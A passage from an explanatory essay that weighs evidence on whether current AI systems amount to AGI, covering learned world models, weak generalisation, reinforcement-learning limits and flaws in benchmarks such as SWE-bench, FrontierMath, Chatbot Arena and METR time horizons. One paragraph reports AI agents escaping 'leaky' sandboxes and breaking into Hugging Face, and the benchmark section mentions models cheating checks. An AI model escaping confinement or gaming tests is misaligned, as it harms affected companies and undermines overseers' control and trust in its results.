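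Vafa and colleagues also gave a smaller version of the task to o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun at the origin, together with ten force values labelled only as "outcomes", and had to predict the other outcomes. In the printed example, the outcome at position (−26.06, −7.01) is about 2.908 × 10⁻⁵. Multiplying it by the squared distance, 728.3, gives 0.0212, and the other outcome shown gives the same number. Dividing 0.0212 by the squared distance at any other position therefore gives the missing outcome, such as 3.23 × 10⁻⁵ at (−20.28, −15.66). Most of the models' answers were poor, although Newton's law surely appeared many times in the training data of all three. The test used only five solar systems and models from 2025, so it is at most suggestive about current systems.

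Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the original failure to how Vafa's team had represented positions. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so the model had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. Liu's team used ordinary numbers and added small random errors to the training inputs, which made the model less sensitive to its own errors. They then varied how many past positions the model received and measured how well its internal activity matched various physical quantities, using R², on which a perfect match scores 1.

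| Past positions available | Match with the shape of the ellipse | Match with Newton's force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

Two positions are enough in Newton's physics because they give the planet's location and velocity, and the force then determines where it goes next. The result shows that this kind of network can represent Newton's force. But Liu and colleagues chose a window of two because they already knew the physics, and the models with longer windows predicted orbits better. Training for accurate prediction alone would therefore favour Kepler's solution. Liu and colleagues also studied a simpler version of the problem and didn't repeat Vafa's test of whether the model applies the law to a new task.

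### The board inside Othello-GPT

Some researchers have found that sequence models represent more of the world than LeCun's argument suggests. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model, Othello-GPT, to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. It was never given a board or the rules. A second, much smaller network could still identify which player held each square from Othello-GPT's internal activity. When Li's team changed this activity to match a different board, Othello-GPT's predicted moves changed to suit that board, which showed that it was using its representation of the board to predict moves.

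Vafa's later tests suggest that such representations depend heavily on the training data. In 2024, a model trained on artificially generated Othello games did well on the team's stricter checks and kept playing legal moves after forced detours. A model trained on championship games failed immediately. Champions avoid bad moves, so their games cover fewer of the legal positions.

In 2025, the team trained Othello models further to output the whole board. The models often got squares wrong but still had the right set of legal moves. This makes sense, because predicting the next move requires only the parts of the board that affect that move. So a sequence model can contain a real and useful representation of its world that isn't detailed enough for a different task.

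### Video models, robots and driverless taxis

LeCun wrote in 2022 that the best systems were still very far from human reliability at driving. By 2025, Waymo's taxis were carrying paying passengers with nobody at the wheel in several American cities, and the company's own studies reported far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers had in the same areas. His remark is out of date for those areas. His point about learning still holds, because the taxis depend on detailed maps, laser sensors and millions of miles of driving data, while a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice.

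Robots have also improved through methods closer to language models than to JEPA. Google's RT-2 (2023) and Physical Intelligence's π0.5 (2025) are models trained on text and images, then trained further to produce robot movements. Robots controlled by π0.5 could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though they made mistakes. Training on text and images therefore helps a model control a robot, but neither model was close to a child's general competence.

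Video models challenge his view that predicting pixels is the wrong approach. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (2025) turns a written description into a scene that a user can explore for a few minutes. It generates each new frame to fit the user's movements, so it must predict some consequences of actions. But the Physics-IQ benchmark, from early 2025, compared generated videos with films of real experiments and found that the models predicted the physics poorly, and that their accuracy was unrelated to how realistic the videos looked. Newer generators may do better.

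### Definitions with and without physical skill

Physical ability counts under some definitions of AGI and hardly at all under others. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the question about the first general AI system requires the system to assemble a complicated model car, while the question about "weakly general" AI does not. OpenAI's definition refers to "most economically valuable work" without specifying whether that includes physical work. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023) restricts its definition to cognitive tasks, and checklists of mental abilities generally do the same.

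If a definition of AGI includes physical work, the limits of robots are strong evidence against the claim that AGI has arrived, but weaker evidence against the claim that it is near. Driverless taxis went from unreliable prototypes to a commercial service within a few years. However, that took a great deal of work on a single skill, and a general household robot would need thousands of skills.

If AGI is defined purely by cognitive ability, LeCun's argument matters only if a poor grasp of the physical world also limits abstract thought, and the recent evidence is against him on this. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games and needed fewer moves than people on most levels. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, which must have taken many steps that depended on one another. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*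 (Forlini, 2026), LeCun blamed recent incidents of this kind on "leaky" sandboxes, the barriers meant to confine the agents, and said that the agents were doing what people had asked of them. Even if he is right, the attack suggests that language-model agents can predict consequences well enough to plan in software.

Games and computer networks still suit language models unusually well, because text or code can describe their states exactly. Designing a bridge, diagnosing a patient from a scan and planning a laboratory experiment are also mostly cognitive work, but they depend on a physical world that text only partly describes. Testing models on unfamiliar cases of such work would evaluate LeCun's argument more fairly than testing them on chess-like games or folding laundry.

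## Weak generalisation and no lasting learning after training

LeCun's argument is mainly about what AI systems learn from. Other builders think the greater weakness lies in how they learn. In the autumn of 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Richard Sutton, Andrej Karpathy and Ilya Sutskever, who all said that something basic was missing. Commentators often quote them together, but they were making several different complaints:

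- Models have poor sample efficiency, which means they need far more examples than a person to reach the same level of skill.
- Skills transfer poorly, so training on one kind of task does little for performance on another.
- Models learn nothing lasting in use.

A system can have one of these faults without the others, so evidence of one is not evidence of the others. A language model can learn an invented word from a single explanation and use it correctly at once, but it won't know the word in the next conversation. A chess program that adjusts its weights after every game keeps what it learns, but it may need millions of games and get no better at draughts.

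### The student who practised for 10,000 hours

In Patel's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, recorded in November 2025, Sutskever said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He was puzzled that they did so well on hard tests but had so little economic effect. A model might fix one bug in a program by introducing another, then bring back the first when the user complained about the second. One possible explanation, he said, was that companies have to choose tasks for reinforcement learning, and researchers who want good scores at the next launch choose tasks that resemble the tests. Scores then rise faster than usefulness if skills transfer poorly.

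Sutskever compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks a model is like a more extreme version of the first student, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and generate more. The analogy combines two complaints. The second student's quick progress illustrates sample efficiency, and the better career illustrates transfer. These abilities may well go together in people, but a machine could have one without the other.

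Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, while a 15-year-old has probably heard and read a few hundred million words, tens of thousands of times fewer. The comparison is a little unfair to the model, which has learned many more facts and languages. Sutskever accepts that the teenager knows much less, but thinks the teenager knows it more deeply. The comparison also covers only the first stage of training. Within a single task, the best models can now learn from little experience. GPT-6 Astra, for example, needed fewer moves than people on most levels of ARC-AGI-3.

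People might learn quickly because evolution prepared them to. Sutskever finds this plausible for vision and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. But they did not need programming, so he infers that people have a better general method of learning than AI models do. This doesn't quite follow, since people may do mathematics and programming with faculties that evolved for space, quantity and language. He also accepts that neurons may do more computing than researchers think. He said he had opinions about the missing principle but could not discuss them freely. His company had raised $3 billion by then, so he had a commercial reason not to.

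### Whether skills carry over

In Patel's *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, from September 2025, Sutton said, "We're not seeing transfer anywhere." Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Sutton argues that this finds a solution to the training problems, but that if several solutions fit, nothing in the procedure favours one that also works on other problems. When a model does generalise well, he thinks it is because researchers kept adjusting things until it did.

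That is too strong as a general claim. For simple linear classifiers, theorists have proved that gradient descent converges to the boundary that separates two separable classes by the widest margin, which often generalises well. Nobody has a comparable guarantee for large language models, so Sutton may still be right that their success on new problems owes much to trial and error by their developers.

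Patel objected that models that once failed at basic arithmetic could now solve Mathematical Olympiad problems. Sutton replied that nobody knows what the models have already seen, and that finding the only method that solves a set of problems isn't generalisation. His first point is fair, and the same doubt applies to the ARC scores. His second point makes his claim very hard to test in mathematics. Software design is a better test because many programs can meet the same specification, and some are much easier to extend than others. Patel thought models were improving at software design, and Sutton answered only that nothing in the algorithm would cause them to improve.

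Karpathy had just written nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that build a small imitation of ChatGPT from start to finish. In Patel's *AGI is still a decade away*, from October 2025, he described how coding models kept misreading it because it didn't look like ordinary code. He had written his own routine to synchronise eight graphics processors, and the models kept trying to replace it with the standard one. He suspected that they relied too much on remembered knowledge, and wanted researchers to find a way to remove much of it while keeping the "cognitive core" that solves problems.

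Karpathy's experience with nanochat is useful evidence of weak transfer, since he knew exactly what was unusual about his program. But it was one project, and in January 2026 he wrote on X that between November and December he had gone from doing about 80% of his programming by hand and with autocomplete to leaving about 80% of it to agents, though they still made subtle conceptual mistakes. Nanochat therefore can't support the claim that coding agents are of little use on serious work today.

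John Schulman co-founded OpenAI, led the training work behind ChatGPT and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines. In Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (September 2026), he said that people greet each new model as AGI and then, after a month or so of use, find that it "starts to feel dumb". Models have weaker judgement than people in some areas and can't check their own work well enough. These weaknesses limit what their other abilities can achieve, so a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make its user 100 times as productive.

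The part of a job that AI doesn't speed up limits the total gain. If AI makes a share f of a job s times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole job goes 1/((1 − f) + f/s) times faster. If 80% of the work goes 100 times faster, the whole job goes only about 4.8 times faster. Even if that 80% took no time at all, the job would go only five times faster.

Weak generalisation helps explain why superhuman conversation might not bring AGI. According to daily.dev's *ChatGPT co-inventor says chat models were never going to get us to AGI*, Schulman now thinks that training models to be good at chat was the wrong goal. The page doesn't quote him, and its suggestion that AGI is nowhere near fits badly with his September forecast that it was a matter of years away. In Patel's discussion, Schulman blamed particular weaknesses that each new model partly fixes. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer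 of the AI company Zyphra, told Patel that transfer from reinforcement learning already happens in practice, and that a permanent gap between test scores and real work was possible but unlikely.

### A thin signal

Karpathy criticised reinforcement learning more sharply than any other stage of training. It relies on a single judgement of the final answer, so a correct answer makes every step of the attempt more likely, including any wrong turns. Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw". A person would instead review the solution and decide which parts had gone well.

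When a model is trained on right-or-wrong verdicts, each verdict carries at most one bit of information on average. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits, which is 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.29 bits when it is 5% and 0.05 bits when it is 0.5%. One verdict may cover an attempt of 10,000 tokens, whereas in the first stage of training the model gets a correction at every token.

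Sutton and Sutskever both point to value functions as a remedy. A value function estimates, partway through a task, how well the task will turn out. A chess player who loses a piece for nothing knows at once that something went wrong, and a learner with a good value function can likewise correct the responsible move without waiting for the end of the game. Sutskever expects this to save computing power, but thinks a model could learn the same things more slowly without it. Sutton also wants the agent to learn from everything it observes, by predicting what each action will do and correcting itself when the prediction fails. The agent would then learn mostly from observation, and reward would play a small but crucial part.

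In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated how slowly models improve with reinforcement learning, using charts OpenAI had published for o1, its first reasoning model. When o1 used 100 times as much computing to answer each question, its accuracy on a mathematics contest rose from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much computing for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. On that trend, reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times as much computing to match a hundredfold increase at answer time. Other researchers had estimated that a thousandfold increase at answer time improves a model about as much as a hundredfold increase in the first stage of training. Ord used their estimates to calculate that reinforcement learning would need a millionfold increase to give the same gain.

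Early increases in reinforcement learning added little to total training costs because companies started with so little of it. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of a training budget, a tenfold increase raises the total by 9%. If it already takes half, a tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord concluded that companies had already used up most of the growth that was cheap.

His calculation rests on charts for one early model and one contest, and the charts had no numbers on the axis for computing power. It also assumes that the method stays as inefficient as it was. In the rest of their conversation with Patel, Schulman and Millidge, along with Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at Baseten, tried to explain why reinforcement learning had worked better than the industry expected a year before. The Chinese journalist 张 summarises that discussion in *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How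 far are we from RSI?", meaning recursive self-improvement). Millidge credited much of the success to an earlier stage in which models train on large amounts of artificial reasoning, which he said takes them 80% of the way. He also thought the thin signal helped, because a verdict of right or wrong contains only what matters, while a model that copies worked solutions must match every token, including many that are unimportant.

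Ord's figures are a good reason to doubt that companies can get much further just by spending more on the methods they used in 2024, but they are much weaker evidence about how far companies can get as those methods change.

### New abilities or likelier answers

A more basic doubt is whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything it couldn't already do. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A benchmark score is the average pass@k over its problems.

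Suppose that, before reinforcement learning, a base model solves problems A and B 5% of the time each. After this training, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B.

| Attempts at each problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 50% |
| 14 | 51.2% | 50% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 50% |

The trained model is clearly the better choice for someone who needs an answer at the first attempt. But training has removed a solution the base model could reach, and the base model does better with 14 or more attempts.

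Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained versions solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base versions overtook them as attempts increased. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage points more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The base models also already assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's written reasoning did extend what it could solve.

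With enough attempts, a model can get the right answer by luck. Answers in the AIME, an American school maths contest, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses have a 63% chance of including the right one. Yue's team therefore read the reasoning behind some of the rarest correct answers, and found at least one sound solution for most of those problems. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

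An Nvidia team reached a different conclusion in *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025). They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps, much longer than usual, on 136,000 problems that included logic puzzles and science as well as mathematics and code. The trained model beat the original even when both had many attempts, and it solved some kinds of puzzle that the original had never solved. When a model goes from no successes to frequent ones across a whole family of puzzles, it seems reasonable to say that it has learned something, although the earlier failures don't prove that its chance of success was zero. A model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of about 1%.

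The two results conflict less than their titles suggest. ProRL's gains were largest where the original model was weakest, and on some mathematics tests its pass@k at high k fell, as Yue's team would predict. A controlled study from Carnegie Mellon University, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), trained models on artificial problems so the researchers knew exactly what each model had been trained on. Reinforcement learning extended what the models could solve only when earlier training had left room for improvement and the new problems were slightly harder than those the models could already solve.

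Practitioners' reports from 2026 fit this mixed picture. O'Neill told Patel, in 张's summary, that a model's success rate on a single task can jump from 0.5% to 90% during reinforcement learning. A model with a 0.5% success rate has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts, so by the standard of pass@k it had the ability before the jump. The change is still enormous in practice, because most work has no checker that could pick a good answer out of 1,000. Schulman added that the training reduces variety, so that models reuse the same themes and character names in their stories. Pass@k detects the same narrowing in mathematics.

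The important question for the sufficiency claim is whether the first stage of training limits what later training can achieve. Yue's results suggest that it did with the training methods of early 2025. ProRL suggests that longer and more varied training can raise that limit, but its evidence comes only from a small model that had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison on current systems because leading laboratories don't release the base versions.

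### Substitutes for lasting learning

Karpathy compares a model's context window, the text it can take in at one time, to a person's working memory. People build up something like a context window during the day, and during sleep the brain turns some of it into lasting knowledge. Language models have no such step, so they start every session with the same knowledge. He suggested that a future system might review the day's events, generate practice material from them and adjust a small set of extra weights for each user. For now, developers rely on several substitutes.

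A long context window is the simplest substitute for learning after training, since the model can consult anything in it directly. Karpathy pointed out that a model answers questions about a book roughly correctly from memory, but does much better with the chapter in its context. Patel quantified the difference. The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 stores about 0.07 bits in its weights for each token of training data (70 billion weights of 16 bits, divided by 15 trillion tokens), but about 320 kilobytes of working data for each token in its context, or 35 million times as much. This ratio overstates the gap in information, because the model computes those 320 kilobytes from its weights and the text, and one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits. Even so, a context of a million tokens would need 320 gigabytes of memory, more than twice as much as the weights, although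 newer designs need much less.

Models can also fail to make good use of information in their context. Tencent's *CL-bench* (2026) gives models long documents containing material they could not have learned in training, such as the rules of an invented legal system, and sets tasks that depend on it. GPT-5.1, the best of ten models, completed 23.7% of the tasks. The scoring was strict, since an answer had to satisfy every item on a long checklist, and several stronger models have appeared since. Even so, new employees routinely learn unfamiliar rules from documents in their first week.

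With retrieval, software searches a store of documents and puts the most relevant passages into the model's context. This works for facts that somebody has written down and that a search can find, but less well for judgement, such as a sense of which client complaints are serious. Notes written by the model itself go further, because it can record what it worked out. The best evidence for them comes from ARC-AGI-3, where Astra relied on such notes, though it did far better when the harness also preserved its hidden reasoning. However, those games are short enough that a few pages can hold everything worth remembering about one, whereas a job lasts for years.

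The remaining substitute for lasting learning is to keep retraining the model. O'Neill described how Cursor, which makes programming software, evaluates new versions of its Composer model every five hours and releases a version only if it has improved. This gets close to lasting learning for a product with many users who want similar things, but it works less well for a single company or a single task. After hundreds of small updates, models that train on examples begin to lose general abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Reinforcement learning avoids most of this because it changes the weights very little, but for the same reason it adds little new knowledge. Millidge said that a model trained indefinitely eventually stops improving, so companies have to start again with a new base model.

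Sutton is more hopeful about curing catastrophic forgetting than he was about language models. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports that he has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously. It also reports that he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, a method that keeps resetting a small fraction of a network's least useful units. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), by Sutton and colleagues, showed that ordinary networks gradually lose the ability to learn new tasks. Accuracy on a long series of image tasks fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, and continual backpropagation prevented the decline. But losing the ability to learn new tasks is a different problem from forgetting old ones, so this experiment doesn't establish that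 forgetting is curable. Sequoia is also an investment firm, so it is unlikely to publish doubts about a new company.

### Whether AGI has to learn on the job

Sutton insists on lasting learning because of what he calls the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is too large for anyone to teach a system everything in advance. Much of what makes an employee useful concerns particular colleagues, clients and habits that no training set contains. Sutskever told Patel that a human being "is not an AGI" if the term means something that can already do every job, because people know little at first and learn as they go. He would rather aim for a system like a very able 15-year-old who can learn any profession.

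By that standard, current models clearly fall short, however much they know. If the definition is based on paid work, the answer depends on how well notes, long contexts and frequent retraining can substitute for learning, which they already do to some extent. Sutton's position also seems less absolute than the title of his interview with Patel. According to Sequoia Capital, he now says that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, which still rejects the claim that they are sufficient but gives them a role. Karpathy expects AI systems in ten years still to be giant neural networks trained by gradient descent, and he considers the missing pieces difficult but tractable.

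In *Thoughts on AI progress* (2025), Patel used this complaint to argue against the claim that AGI is near. Companies spend heavily on teaching models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argued that this is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't. The spending is weaker evidence than he suggests, because a company that expects a breakthrough in two years still has products to sell until then, and practice on many different tasks may help a model become a better learner. But the second half of his argument is sound for any definition of AGI that requires the ability to pick up new work as people do. Anyone who uses such a definition and claims AGI is near needs a reason to think the problem will be solved soon.

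Even a model that could retain what it learned after training might not know what to learn. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said that coming up with a good question or hypothesis was much harder than solving a problem posed by someone else, and that AI still couldn't do it. He also noted that checking an answer in natural science may require an experiment, which takes far longer than running a program. Millidge, according to 张, makes the related point that an AI improving itself without people would have to set a goal, pursue it, judge the result and choose the next goal, and keep doing so for a long time without going astray. Companies now use reinforcement learning mainly to train models to pursue goals, since people choose the problems and write the programs that check the answers.

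## Faults in the benchmarks themselves

The people who choose a benchmark's problems and write the programs that check the answers make mistakes. A model's score can be too high because the questions were in its training data, because it found a way to cheat, or because its developer entered it many times and published only the best result. A score can also be too low because the checker rejects correct answers. Even an accurate score may be poor evidence of the ability the benchmark is named after.

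### Correct solutions marked wrong

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 repair jobs from public software projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of a fault, changes the code, and passes if hidden tests succeed. In 2024 OpenAI had programmers pick these 500 from a larger set that contained too many unfair problems. In February 2026 the company said the set was no longer a good measure of coding ability.

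OpenAI's auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the description didn't specify, such as the name of a function. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the description didn't mention. The faulty problems, about 82 in all, make up 16% of the benchmark.

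The audit also found contamination, because leading models could reproduce the original programmer's repair for some problems. The two faults make each other worse, since a model that has memorized the original repair will use the function name the tests require, while one that works out its own repair will probably fail.

The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, but this is weak evidence that progress in programming was slowing. If those 82 problems reject nearly every independent solution, a flawless programmer who had never seen them would score only about 84%. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which comes partly from companies' private code and so is less likely to be in the training data.

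FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, had errors on a larger scale. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, published a corrected version in June 2026 that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. Tier 4, the hardest part, shrank from 50 problems to 43. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score on it was about 5%, and in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set.

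The corrections can't explain most of that rise. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty, 29 were still sound, and the best model of 2025 solved only two or three. Contamination is harder to rule out. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to many of the problems, so outsiders have to trust that it did not train on them.

Faults in a benchmark can also give models of different ability the same score. Suppose one model can do 80% of the jobs in a benchmark, but 16% of the jobs have tests that reject its solutions. It scores 84% of 80%, or about 67%. Another model can do only half the jobs, which would earn it 42% on the same tests, but it has memorised accepted solutions to a further 25% of the jobs, so it also scores 67%. A high score is therefore weak evidence that AGI has arrived until somebody has looked for contamination and cheating, and a low score is weak evidence of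 a missing ability until somebody has checked that a competent person could pass.

### Publishing only the best result

Chatbot Arena rates models by users' votes instead of an answer key. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) explains that users put a question to two unnamed models and pick the answer they find more helpful. The site converts the votes into ratings, so that a model rated A should beat one rated B with probability 1/(1 + 10^((B − A)/400)). A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the votes.

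*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the rating they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best rating by about 100 points. An experiment on the live site confirmed that companies gain by entering several versions, even identical ones.

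The gain from testing identical versions is luck. If chance gives each rating a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of ten identical models will be rated about 15 points too high on average. A gain of 100 points would therefore have to come mainly from real differences in how much users like the versions. A company that releases the best of these has an unfair advantage over rivals who couldn't test as many, but the rating isn't false. Meta did something worse with Llama 4 when it advertised the rating of a version tuned for conversation but released a different version that ranked far lower.

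Several members of Singh's team worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised, though anyone can check their statistical argument. Even a fair Arena rating measures only what users prefer, and *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* warns that models can overfit to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

### Whether a test measures what its name promises

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure. The rewording tests on GSM8K were one attempt to find out whether the benchmark actually measured reasoning. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences. About half of the benchmarks were meant to measure something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without a clear definition. Only 16% of the articles used statistical tests or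 estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

Psychologists also check a test against other tests. Two tests of the same ability should agree closely (convergent validity), and tests of different abilities should agree less (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both checks to 56 AI benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analyses the scores of 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Across eight benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming, scores on every pair of benchmarks were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.82. For 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks, a single weighted sum of the scores accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with a typical 40–60% for human intelligence tests.

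Scores on different benchmarks can rise together even if the models don't have an unusual degree of general intelligence. Krakauer points out that later models are better at everything, companies train them on much the same text, and laboratories work to improve scores on known benchmarks. Any of these would have this effect. A company that announces records on five benchmarks may therefore be offering little more than one piece of evidence.

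Among models released after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived, a single combined score could explain 64% of the variation in results on four benchmarks, down from a peak of 92%. Krakauer suggests that models were starting to specialise. But he had only four models from that period, and with so few, even unrelated scores could give a figure like 64%.

### Scoring that rewards guesses

Language models often state plausible falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a team mostly at OpenAI asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

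Kalai and colleagues trace the problem to both stages of training. In the first stage, a model would learn to make errors even if every sentence in its training data were true. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the team's theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

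Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead of guessing, but most benchmarks discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, so a model scores higher if it always guesses.

A penalty for wrong answers makes guessing worthwhile only when the model is likely enough to be right. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses k points, and the model is right with probability p, a guess earns p − k(1 − p) points on average. That is positive only when p is above k/(1 + k), which is 50% for a penalty of one point and 75% for a penalty of three. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the penalty in the question, so that the confidence needed to justify an answer is clear.

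OpenAI published results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, when it announced the paper. The last two columns of the table show those results per 100 questions, with the penalties applied.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | −51 | −201 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | −4 | −56 |

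o4-mini scores slightly better on accuracy alone, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. With either penalty, it scores far worse, and a model that declined every question would beat both models with a score of zero.

This makes hallucination look less like a permanent limit of language models, since a model can avoid it by declining to answer. But the model has to estimate its chance of being right, and a change in scoring only gives laboratories a reason to train that skill. The argument also applies most clearly to questions with short answers. A model writing a long legal brief has to avoid false citations without declining the whole task.

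### Ability measured in hours of human work

People who expect AGI soon often rely on METR's time horizon. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that AI agents seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the knowledge or skill needed for single steps. It therefore measured a task's difficulty by how long the task takes a person with suitable expertise. Models from early 2025 almost always succeeded at tasks that took people under four minutes, but seldom at tasks that took more than four hours.

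METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* keeps the estimates up to date. For each model, METR fits the curve

ln(p/(1 − p)) = b(log₂ h − log₂ t)

where p is the chance of success at a task that takes a person time t. The left side is the log-odds of success, which fall by b each time the task doubles in length. When t equals h, they are zero and p is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon.

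METR tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, in the spring of 2026 and put its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam gives the model's 80% horizon as 4 hours. The log-odds of 80% are 1.39, and 4 hours is two doublings short of 16, so b is about 0.69. With that value, the odds of success are 16 hours divided by the length of the task.

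| Length of task for a person | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 96 to 1 | 99% |
| 50 minutes | 19 to 1 | 95% |
| 4 hours | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 64 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, complained that 50% success is a low bar and that METR gives no figures for 95% or 99%. The curve implies horizons of about 50 minutes at 95% and 10 minutes at 99%, which supports his point that a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can reliably do 16-hour tasks. These two figures are less trustworthy than the others, because a few broken tasks could keep even a perfect model below 99%.

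Marcus also objected that the tasks cover only software, so the chart can't show that Mythos does most of what people do in 16 hours. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the chart is almost worthless as evidence about automation. He relies partly on METR's own account of how its tasks differ from ordinary work: all can be scored automatically, none involves other agents, and few punish a single mistake or require the careful use of a limited resource. He also thinks METR used far too few human testers and recruited too many of them from its own contacts.

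METR's task lengths depend on whom it times. According to Naam, it uses the times of generally skilled programmers, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster. A 16-hour task could then take less than two hours for someone who knows the code. This doesn't affect the growth rate if the ratio is the same for short and long tasks, but it does affect claims about which employees a model could replace. Naam's larger argument is that records from OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons in the laboratories' own research.

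Witkin's conclusion seems too strong. Each generation of models did much better than the last on the same set of tasks, and that steady improvement is hard to explain by the tasks being unrealistic. Their lack of realism is a better reason to doubt that a given number of hours on the benchmark is equivalent to the same number of hours of office work.

### Running out of hard tasks

METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to estimate its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that would take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026, *Time Horizon 1.1*). The next month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which solved some of the hardest tasks. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s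 getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

One problem is that 31 tasks are too few for a precise estimate. If a model solves about half of them, chance alone leaves its success rate uncertain by about 18 percentage points either way. On the curve for Mythos, that would put the horizon anywhere from half to twice the estimate. The slope of the curve and the human times are uncertain too. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical accident. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours on these tasks unreliable, so it gave Mythos only a lower bound. Marcus replied that plenty of room remained at 80% success, which is true and makes the 80% horizon the more useful figure for the best models.

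Another set of tasks, which measures what models can do without first writing out their reasoning, has also nearly run out of hard tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's 50% horizon under this restriction between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably at 15–40 minutes. The same testers had predicted, from data up to April 2026, that such horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028. A test that runs out of hard tasks can therefore hide rapid progress as easily as it can give a false impression of it.

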